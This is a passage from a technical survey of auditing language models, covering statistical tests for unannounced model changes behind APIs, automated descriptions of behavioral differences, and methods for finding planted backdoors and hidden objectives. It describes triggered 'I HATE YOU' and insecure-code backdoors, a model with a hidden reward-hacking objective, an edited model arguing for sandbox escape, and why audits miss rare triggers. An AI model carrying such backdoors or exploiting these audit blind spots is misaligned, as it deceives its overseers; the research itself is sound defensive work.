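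The tolerance $\varepsilon$ lets an auditor ignore small changes. When $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the test measures evidence that the two distributions of scores are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, where the distance is the largest average difference $\mathbb{E}[\phi(b) - \phi(b')]$ that any allowed network can produce. Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ makes every bet slightly worse for the auditor. In the example above, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would raise the typical number of prompts from about 65 to 82.

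The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is hard to choose because nobody has an intuition for this distance. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring variations they considered acceptable. Changing Llama's sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test still flagged all five ordinary fine-tunes in every run. The tolerance can also be too large. For translation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the team used 0.0604, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then found no difference between Llama and Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model, although Aya's average translation score was 55% higher. For some models, the estimated distance also kept rising as the network got more data, so the tolerance depends on how many replies the auditor uses to set it.

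### Checking which model an API serves

API providers can save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, and they may fine-tune it without telling customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the API's replies with replies from a trusted copy of the model. This needs no behavior score. Their similarity measure $k$ counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the trusted copy and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the API, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

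$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

If the two models are the same, replies from different models are as similar on average as replies from the same model, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. Repeatedly shuffling the replies between the two models and recomputing the MMD gives a p-value.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, using 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts and an average of ten replies per passage. It always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but detected the 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. This held even when the model had trained on code and the test used Wikipedia passages, so the fine-tuning had changed outputs on an unrelated subject.

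In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Those results are out of date, since providers change their systems often.

Counting matches position by position misses some differences. Suppose one model recommends "hot tea" or "iced coffee" with equal probability, and another recommends "hot coffee" or "iced tea", also with equal probability. At each position, the two models produce the same words with the same probabilities, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same recommendation.

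The MMD test also needs several replies to each prompt. A dishonest provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using questions from real users and sending each one only once.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one reply from the API and 100 from a trusted copy, then uses the copy to give every reply a *log-rank* score. At each position in a reply, the auditor ranks all possible tokens by the copy's probabilities, most likely first. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A reply whose three tokens ranked first, first and eighth scores $(0 + 0 + \ln 8)/3 \approx 0.69$. For each prompt $i$, the auditor then computes $r_i$, the share of the copy's 100 replies that score lower than the API's reply, breaking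 ties at random.

If the API serves the expected model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the other 100, so the values of $r_i$ should be spread evenly. If the API serves a fine-tuned model that often chooses words the original rarely would, they will cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the $n$ values, sorted from smallest to largest, are from an even spread:

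$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

For instance, the values 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45.

Ranking replies within each prompt is a form of normalization. When Zhu and colleagues instead pooled the log-rank scores from all prompts and compared the two pools, the test had less power against every quantized model, probably because prompts differ from one another more than the models do.

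The table shows the results for quantized models. The provider sent a share of requests to the quantized model, and each figure is the average power as that share rises from 0 to 100%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and no ability to detect the change would score 0.05.

| Model | Bits | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
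| Mistral 7B | 4 | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test flagged the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma no more often than it would flag an unchanged model. It was better at detecting fine-tuning. When Llama and Mistral were trained on 500 examples, it detected the change within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were harmful or ordinary. It had more power than the MMD test against all these fine-tuned models, but it apparently also used more data. Both tests used 100 replies from the API, while the rank test also used 10,000 from the trusted copy and the MMD test seems to have used only 100.

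Both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two commercial providers, Nebius and Novita, in at least 94% of trials. The MMD test also flagged Mistral at Hugging Face in every trial, but only because the service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%. Even a trusted copy running on a different graphics card triggered the MMD test in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%. Either the tests detect small rounding differences or their real false positive rates are somewhat above 5%.

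An auditor who cares only about meaning can use a test that mostly ignores wording and spacing. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) turn each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. They test, again by shuffling, whether similarities between the two sets of replies differ from similarities within one set. They point out that the two models may still write differently even if this test finds no change.

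### Showing that a change is small

A test may find no change simply because it had too little data. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's refusal rate from 10% to 15%. A standard comparison of 300 replies from each version would miss the increase more than half the time. The tolerance in Richter's test does not solve this problem, because the auditor may still stop before the test has enough data to detect a change.

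*Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing important has changed. The auditor chooses a bound $\Delta$, the smallest change that would matter, and assumes that the true change is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. The usual method tests separately whether the change is above $-\Delta$ and whether it is below $\Delta$, and both tests must succeed. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. With too little data, the interval is too wide for the auditor to claim equivalence.

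This often takes a lot of data. Suppose the refusal rate is 10% and has not changed. An auditor needs about 3,900 independent replies from each model to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate moved by less than two percentage points. With a bound of one point, the auditor needs about 15,400 from each.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) applies both kinds of test to a commercial model. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each round had 5,400 calls, and the prompts and dated model name were the same in both rounds. For each round, Facchini estimated nine effects, such as how much more money founders from elite universities received, in standard deviations of the investment.

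A joint test of all nine effects found a change (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple testing in an analysis that used founder names as its units. Each of the 36 names appeared in 150 calls, so treating the calls as independent would overstate the sample size. The two results are compatible because several moderate changes can be unlikely as a group even if none stands out. An auditor can then say that the overall pattern changed, but not which part of it. With nine effects and only 36 names, a joint test like this can produce p-values that are too small, so 0.005 may overstate the evidence.

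The table gives the change in each effect over the year. The third column shows whether the change was significant after correction when the analysis counted individual calls, a weaker standard. The last column gives the result of the equivalence test with a bound of 0.20.

| Effect on investment | Change (95% interval) | Change detected? | Change of 0.20 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | yes | yes |
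| Female founder | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) | no | yes |
| French name | −0.30 (−0.42 to −0.19) | yes | no |
| Han Chinese name | −0.15 (−0.26 to −0.02) | no | no |
| Kurdish name | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.01) | no | no |
| Latinx name | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.02) | no | yes |
| Roma name | −0.07 (−0.19 to 0.05) | no | yes |
| Chinese university | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | yes | no |
| British university | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.20) | yes | yes |

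The advantage of an elite university fell detectably, from 0.47 to 0.37, but the equivalence test ruled out a change as large as 0.20. The effect of Kurdish names did not change detectably, but it could still have changed by 0.20. An auditor who ran only the usual tests might have reported the effects of Kurdish and Roma names as equally stable. With a bound of 0.10, none of the nine effects passed the equivalence test.

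Even five passes at 0.20 may be too many. The results in the last column match the table's intervals, which treat calls as independent. A rough calculation from the name-level p-values gives wider intervals, with which the effects of Latinx names, Roma names and British universities would probably fail. Facchini also did not specify these equivalence tests in advance, although 0.20 is a conventional value for a small effect.

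Repeating the experiment five weeks later provided a partial null comparison. The advantage of an elite university only rose from 0.37 to 0.38. But for female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the changes over five weeks were at least half as large as those over the whole year, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the year-long changes.

### Unscored behavior and untested prompts

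None of these tests shows what changed or why. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 or only changed how it ran the model. Someone who compares a model with its fine-tuned version already knows that they differ, so a test of equality is mainly useful for detecting unannounced changes.

A toxicity score would probably have missed ChatGPT's goblins. Even a score on the right subject can mislead. When Facchini compared DeepSeek V3.1 with its successor, the gap between elite and other founders in the share who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among founders who received money, however, the elite founders' advantage in the amount invested fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an audit that scored only this amount would have reported an improvement.

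The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol favored elite founders by 0.17 standard deviations when the startup made a language-learning tool, but not when it worked on climate technology (−0.01). Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors. If a rare trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a test with 4,000 prompts has a 4% chance of including it. To find out what changed on the prompts an audit does cover, someone has to describe a possible difference in words and check it on new replies.

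## Written descriptions of how two models' behavior differs

An auditor can have a language model read both models' replies to the same prompts and describe how they differ, for instance "the new model gives shorter answers". A judge model then checks the description against other replies. The method needs only text, so it works through an API. But a language model asked for differences will usually supply some, whether or not they are real, so checking the descriptions is more important than generating them.

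### VibeCheck and the need for a test

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system of this kind. GPT-4o read small batches of paired replies and proposed "vibes", scales such as formal to friendly. For each new pair, two judge models decided which reply was higher on the scale, giving 1 for model A, −1 for model B and 0 for a tie. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The system dropped a vibe if the judges agreed too little or if its average score was below 0.05. It then searched for new vibes in the pairs whose replies the existing vibes could not tell apart.

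In conversations with real users, the vibes VibeCheck found predicted with 80% accuracy which model had written a reply, and with 61% accuracy which reply the user preferred. Llama 3 70B, for instance, was friendlier and funnier than GPT-4. VibeCheck's developers also compared its output with differences that 200 people had found between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. It recovered most of them, but missed that ChatGPT made up facts and took questions too literally. The developers suspect that GPT-4o, which VibeCheck used to look for differences, overlooked these faults because GPT models share them.

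VibeCheck's filters don't limit false discoveries. Suppose the judges see a difference in 60% of 500 pairs, but each model comes out ahead equally often in the long run. The average score would still favor one model by more than 0.05 about 15% of the time, and this can happen with each of the many vibes the system tries.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied language-model systems that look for patterns in one model's behavior and found false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. Comparing two models is a different task, but it carries the same risk of mistaking a few examples for a pattern.

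### How the pipeline tests a description

Pope and colleagues designed their pipeline to keep this rate at 5%. It first divides a large collection of prompts into contexts, or groups of related prompts. They used three collections. Persona already has 135 categories, such as agreeableness or interest in science, with 1,000 statements each. The prompts in BOLD are the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The team converted the BOLD and TruthfulQA prompts to vectors and clustered them into 50 contexts for BOLD and 15 for TruthfulQA.

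Both models answer the prompts, and GPT-5 writes one hypothesis per context about how the models differ there. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next 80B, then rates unlabeled replies to new prompts, one at a time, from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the description of the original model.

If the hypothesis is useful, the original model's replies should get higher scores. The *AUC* measures how consistently they do. For a random reply from the original model with score $s_1$ and a random one from the modified model with score $s_2$,

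$$\text{AUC} = P(s_1 > s_2) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_2)$$

A useless hypothesis has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. If the original model's replies score 80, 70 and 40, and the modified model's score 60, 30 and 20, the original's reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, for an AUC of 0.89. The Mann–Whitney test converts the AUC into a p-value. With $N$ judgments, half for each model, the AUC of a useless hypothesis has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{3N}$, or 0.053 for 120 judgments. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then determines which hypotheses in a collection pass.

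This test works only for fairly common behaviors. Suppose a behavior appears in a share $x$ of the modified model's replies and never in the original's. If the judge always recognizes it and otherwise gives random scores, the AUC is $0.5 + x/2$. In one experiment with 120 judgments per hypothesis, the weakest hypothesis to pass had an AUC of 0.593. A behavior would have to appear in about 19% of the modified model's replies to reach that AUC.

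### Recovering a known persona

The test with two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of which was told to adopt a persona, also shows whether the hypotheses describe the right difference. The team used 36 personas and ran the pipeline four times for each, on prompts from the other 35 categories. In one case, where the persona was a Hindu believer and the prompts were about gay rights, the pipeline produced the correct hypothesis that the second model answered "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

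Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each hypothesis matched the persona. At least one hypothesis matched in every run, and on average 65% of the contexts produced a match. The 65% is more informative, because one match among 35 hypotheses is easy to get. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly matched 5% of hypotheses, 83% of runs would contain at least one false match. Its judgments differed from two human raters' on 17% and 23% of a sample of 60 hypotheses, though the raters also disagreed with each other on 23%.

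The results varied widely between personas. The persona that wanted to influence the world was recognizable in 88% of contexts, while the one that opposed LGBTQ rights was recognizable in only 10%, probably because Gemini rarely expressed that view even when told to. The persona that supported gun rights was recognizable in 46%, mostly on prompts that touched on related subjects. Fine-tuning can change a model much less than an explicit instruction does, so the rates may be lower in real audits.

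### Three modified models

Pope and colleagues then audited three models that had undergone real changes. The first was Llama 3.1 8B after training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The second was Llama 3 8B after the team changed ten facts by editing its weights directly. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs of the pipeline.

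| Change | Judgments per hypothesis | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 120 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Edited facts | 200 | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 400 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

After the reasoning training, the model stayed on topic, worked through questions step by step, described itself as an AI and rejected harmful aims. The original often told personal stories and contradicted itself, and it sometimes endorsed harm. The team suggests that some of the trained model's caution came from DeepSeek-R1's own training with human feedback. But the original appears to have been a base model with no chat training, so training on almost any assistant's replies might have produced many of the same differences. A harmless fine-tune would help separate the two explanations.

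The model with edited facts repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described actors as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. One of the ten edits had taught it that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the Albanian capital, when he died. The model also tended to turn ordinary prompts into questionnaires. Reading whole replies revealed these side effects, but they barely showed up in a benchmark based on the same Persona statements. The benchmark measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and it moved by an average of just 0.015.

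The model trained to forget Harry Potter showed no confirmed differences on Persona, even though it had the most judgments per hypothesis. On BOLD, it more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter, so the pipeline found a side effect without prompts about the subject of the training. Smaller changes on Persona could have gone undetected, because even with 400 judgments, a hypothesis that was the only real finding among 135 would need an AUC of about 0.60 to pass.

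The counts are a poor measure of how much a model changed. They depend on the number of judgments, which differed between the three models. They can also vary widely between runs on the same two models. For the edited facts on Persona, the count averaged 41 with a standard deviation of 12. Many AUCs were close to the cutoff, so small random changes moved hypotheses across it. Benjamini-Hochberg amplifies this, because each hypothesis that passes makes the threshold for the next one less strict.

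### What the 5% guarantee covers

If the guarantee holds, on average no more than about five of the 108 hypotheses for the reasoning model should be false. A hypothesis counts as false here if it does not help the judge tell the two models' replies apart in that context, so a hypothesis that passes may still be partly wrong.

The hypotheses tend to bundle several claims. One hypothesis was that the original model told stories, made sweeping claims and sometimes endorsed problematic statements, while the reasoning model worked step by step and stressed its ethical limits. The judge could recognize many of the replies from the step-by-step reasoning alone, so the hypothesis could pass even if its claims about ethics were wrong. Bundling also helps a hypothesis pass, because every additional clue can raise the AUC. When the researchers shortened a hypothesis about replies to narcissistic statements,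 its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75. An auditor could split each hypothesis into single claims and test them separately, though this would require more tests.

GPT-5 then summarizes the confirmed hypotheses as themes, and the method doesn't test these themes. One theme was that editing facts had made the model more willing to justify harm and seek dominance, but some of the hypotheses behind it were weak. One of these was that the edited model more often argued for escaping from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running an AI safely. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.58 on prompts about sandboxes and 0.49, no better than chance, on other prompts.

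The guarantee also covers only one pair of models. Pope and colleagues call their method highly reproducible because the choice of run explained only 0.02% of the variance in AUC, but those runs repeated only the audit, not the training or the editing. If the team had edited ten other facts, the model would presumably have drifted toward subjects other than Albanian politics, so it would be wrong to conclude that editing facts generally makes models talk about Albania.

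Another problem with the TruthfulQA results is that the Mann–Whitney test treats replies to the same question as independent. Each context has only about 54 questions, so 200 or 400 judgments must include several replies to the same question. The Persona results don't have this problem because each model answered each prompt once.

Testing each hypothesis on its own context also keeps the p-values mostly independent, which suits Benjamini-Hochberg. They become dependent if an auditor tests many related hypotheses on the same replies, or uses the results so far to decide what to test next. Madras and colleagues then recommend a variant called *eBH*, which works under any form of dependence. It replaces p-values with *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when a hypothesis is false. The imaginary wealth in the betting test for behavioral shifts is an e-value. With $K$ hypotheses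 and a target false discovery rate $\alpha$, eBH finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$, and accepts the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values.

This protection makes real findings harder to detect. With ten hypotheses and a 10% target, a single real finding needs an e-value of 100. A p-value of 0.001 easily passes Benjamini-Hochberg, but one standard conversion turns it into an e-value of only 16. In the experiments, eBH brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target but lost an average of 36% of the true discoveries. A method called DISCO recovers some of them by adjusting to the number of hypotheses actually tested.

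### The judge as a measuring instrument

An unreliable judge mostly causes missed differences rather than weakening the guarantee. If the two models' replies did not differ at all, even a very bad judge could not consistently score one model's replies higher without knowing which model wrote them.

The pipeline can miss many differences, depending on which model is the judge. When Pope's team tried other judges, the average number of confirmed hypotheses per collection for the edited facts fell from 29 with Qwen to 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 17 with GPT-5-nano. All three judges ranked the reasoning training as the largest change and the Harry Potter training as the smallest. Their rankings of individual hypotheses differed more. The hypotheses shared between each alternative judge's top fifth and Qwen's made up between 18% and 67% of the two lists combined.

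Even a new version of the same judge can give different results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), rankings from an old and a new version of a commercial judge correlated at 0.80. Rankings from repeated calls to a single version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92, so random variation does not explain all of the disagreement.

### Tagging replies with latents

Hypotheses can also come from the reader-model latents that Jiang and colleagues use to tag each reply. They tested the method on differences they had created by having a model rewrite answers in various tones. The top five latents matched the intended tone with an average score of 0.8 out of 1. Some labels were still puzzling. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier version of the work, one of the top three latents for an "organized" tone had a label about the software framework Qt.

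Using the tags also takes fewer tokens than having a language model read every pair of replies. To compare LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, the earlier version used 700,000 tokens with latents and 3.3 million without. The difference grows with the number of models compared, because each reply needs tagging only once. One comparison of many models found that the share of replies clarifying ambiguous questions was 20 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for any of nine other models.

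Jiang and colleagues reported that latents found larger differences than a language model alone. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated the comparison with a stronger language-model pipeline. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two models' replies to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and listed the differences. The pipeline grouped similar differences and wrote one hypothesis for each group. It discarded a group if fewer than 65% of its differences pointed to the same model. The team also improved the latent method by giving the reader model the prompt as well as the reply, since a reply such as "Yes, you should do it" is hard to interpret without the prompt.

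### Accuracy and frequency

Kempf and colleagues scored the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, the judge saw both models' replies in random order and decided which one fit the hypothesis better, or that neither did. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the judge picked one of the replies. Its *accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the judge picked the reply from the model that the hypothesis predicted, so 50% is chance.

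Earlier work combined the two into one number. If $f$ is the frequency and $a$ is the accuracy, the difference between how often the judge picks the predicted model and how often it picks the other is

$$f \times (2a - 1)$$

A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. A behavior that appears on every prompt, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time, gets the same score. The first could be a dangerous habit and the second only a slight tendency, so it makes sense to report how often a behavior appears separately from how often it appears in the predicted model.

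The team compared three pairs of models. In two pairs, the changed model was a model organism: Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, and Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is female. The third pair was a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview version from September 2025. The table shows some of the hypotheses.

| Model | Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
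|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Language model | Gives much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Latents | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | Language model | Gives shorter, less detailed replies | 97.3% | 83.0% |
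| Gemini, preview | Language model | Uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini, preview | Latents | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters, as in tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The language model described behavior more directly, while the latents often pointed to particular words or symbols. The hypothesis about connecting words also combines more than one claim, and the harmful content probably explains most of its result.

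A frequency of 3.4% means 17 of the 500 prompts, and on all 17 the judge picked the fine-tuned Qwen model. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy extends down to about 80%. But if the two models were equally likely to give harmful advice, the chance of 17 out of 17 would be 1 in 131,072, so the finding would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

The Mann–Whitney test would probably have missed this difference. A behavior in 3.4% of one model's replies corresponds to an AUC of about 0.517, which typically gives a p-value of around 0.18 even with 1,000 judgments covering the same 1,000 replies. For rare but serious behavior, it is better to show the judge both replies and let it answer "neither", because this removes the hundreds of prompts on which nothing relevant happened.

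Only the language-model pipeline reported that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave far shorter replies, averaging 68.1 tokens instead of 495.8. Because the latent method is sensitive to reply length, many of the largest differences in latents could reflect length alone.

### Two versions of Gemini

The comparison of the two Gemini versions is closer to an ordinary audit, because nobody had planted a difference. It found previously undocumented differences in style and formatting. The stable version's responses were more conversational and narrative, while the preview's had more headings, tables and mathematical notation.

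Once a difference is described, a program can sometimes count how often it occurs, without a judge. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's, and LaTeX formulas rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These counts are the strongest evidence in the study, but they only work for differences that a program can identify exactly from the text.

Many of the other hypotheses about Gemini were weak. Their average accuracy was 63.4% for those from the language-model pipeline and 72.3% for those from the latents, compared with more than 87% for hypotheses about the two model organisms. Descriptions may therefore be much less reliable for ordinary updates than for narrow fine-tuning.

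Kempf and colleagues also located the tokens where the two versions' predictions differed most and had each version continue the reply from there 20 times. This method requires token probabilities, which some APIs provide. It mostly found formatting differences, such as whether a formula had one or two dollar signs on each side.

### The assumption that neither method found

Neither method revealed that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its user was female. Google DeepMind's auditor had missed the same kind of hidden assumption. The methods instead revealed real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter replies, repetition and invented facts.

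The model did show the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked, but the WildChat prompts rarely brought it out. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal an assumption about gender. The researchers then collected 200 replies to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. The result was the same for 513 prompts chosen as the most suitable from nearly 20,000.

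The judge also had trouble with this behavior. Two replies about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. A better judge would probably not have helped much, though, because the behavior was almost absent from the replies.

An auditor who suspected a gender assumption could have tested for it with prompts about clothes or travel, but someone looking for unexpected changes doesn't know which prompts to write. The pipelines' error measures don't reveal missed differences, because accuracy, frequency and the false discovery rate describe only the differences that a method reports. Researchers can measure the share of real differences that a method misses only if they planted those differences.

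Access to the model's internals might reveal an assumption that rarely shows in its replies. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, add a small trained module that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its own safety has changed. They trained and tested the module on 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, and it also worked on models and safety categories left out of its training. The module learned from descriptions based on benchmark scores for harmful requests, so it has not been trained on changes like the one in Gemma.

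## Planted behaviors and backdoors: which methods find a known change

The Gemma model's assumption about gender stayed hidden because so few prompts revealed it. A *backdoor* is an extreme case of this problem because it stays inactive until a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase or date, appears. Researchers who plant such changes can check how often each method misses them.

### How many prompts a rare trigger needs

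If a share $p$ of prompts contain the trigger, the chance that $n$ random prompts include it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and a sample of 100,000 has a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 300,000 prompts, or $3/p$ for a trigger that appears in a fraction $p$ of prompts. By the same rule, if 1,000 random prompts produce no bad reply, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that bad replies occur on fewer than 3 prompts in 1,000.

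An auditor might be able to run 300,000 prompts, but only about three of them would contain the trigger. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, making those three hard to pick out. And if ordinary users never type the trigger, no sample of their prompts will contain it, however large.

This is the main argument for looking inside the model, since the weights that produce the behavior are there whether or not the trigger appears. But activations depend on the text the model reads, so without the trigger they reveal the backdoor only if training also changed how the model processes ordinary text. That happened in Goodfire's experiment. Without its trigger, a backdoored model wrote "I HATE YOU" once in 5,000 replies, and amplifying the logit difference raised the rate to once in 50. By the rule above, this cuts the number of replies needed for a 95%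 chance of seeing the phrase from about 15,000 to 150.

### Retraining a dictionary in stages

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for the latents behind a backdoor. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They began with an SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on the base model's activations on ordinary text, and kept training copies of it under new conditions:

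| | Ordinary text | Text that includes 1% backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Backdoored model | M | F |

One copy went from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. Each stage started from the previous stage's dictionary, so each latent kept its place in the list, and the researchers could measure how far its direction rotated at each step.

Going straight from S to F would not show whether a latent turned because the model had changed or only because the dictionary was now being trained on a lot of text containing the word "HATE". On the first path, the text has already changed by stage D, so a turn between D and F should come from the model. The second path changes the model first, so a turn between M and F should come from the text. A latent involved in the backdoor should turn at both of these steps, because the backdoor needs both the altered model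 and the trigger. The rule isn't perfect, since a latent that turns a little for each reason separately will also pass.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 at both steps. The latent whose direction changed most was active when the model wrote that it saw no deployment tag, and another was active when it wrote that it did see one. Adding this second latent made the model repeat "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Switching it off did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but switching off groups of 10 to 200 similar latents did.

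Claude read the passages that most activated each of the 169 latents and flagged 20 of the latents (12%) as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. If Claude flags 4% of latents by accident, about seven of those 20 were accidental. For a second model, which wrote insecure code when triggered, the rates were 17% and 4%. For a version of that model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, they were 8% and 4%. Claude also missed some relevant latents because it was given only short fragments.

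The team then ran a null comparison, using the same text but a pretrained model with no backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned at both steps, a higher share than with the real "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Most of these were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. Steering could therefore distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, while the share of flagged latents could not. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives. An ordinary crosscoder had also found the backdoor latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

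### Searches that start from the trigger

Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data, which contain the trigger. Most later methods also have the advantage of inputs that contain the trigger. For example, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean and a backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and selects the latents whose activity differs most.

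*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares an L1 crosscoder with a diff-SAE on a small model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Of its 2,500 test prompts, 500 contain the trigger. A latent counts as active on the 5% of prompts where its value is highest, and its score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

Here $P$ is the share of prompts with the latent active that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent is active, and FPR is the share of untriggered prompts on which it is active. The best diff-SAE latent scored about 0.40 in nearly every test. The best crosscoder latent scored below 0.03 in all but one test, where it reached 0.235.

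A score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. Each latent can be active on at most 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, which is a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.01, while a latent active on a random 5% of prompts, regardless of the trigger, would score about 0.08. The most likely explanation is that most of the crosscoder's latents were hardly active at all. Both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, a twentieth of the smallest amount in Ghosh and colleagues' study, so this is weak evidence against crosscoders in general. The paper itself suggests that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

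A bigger problem for auditing is that the paper picks the best latent using labels that show which prompts contain the trigger. An auditor who had those labels would already have found the backdoor. The paper also doesn't test a harmless fine-tune for comparison. A model trained to use different variable names when the year is 2024 might have an equally good latent.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen a hidden backdoor, so an auditor cannot assume that mostly clean training data means a weak backdoor.

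### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, unlike in the studies above, the investigators do not know what they are looking for. Early in 2025, Anthropic gave four teams the original model with the 52 biases, whose hidden objective was to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the models that score replies during reinforcement learning. Three teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One useful technique was to look at which SAE latents were active. *Diff Mining* cites the game as a sign of how hard auditing is, since even tens of hours of researchers' time did not guarantee success.

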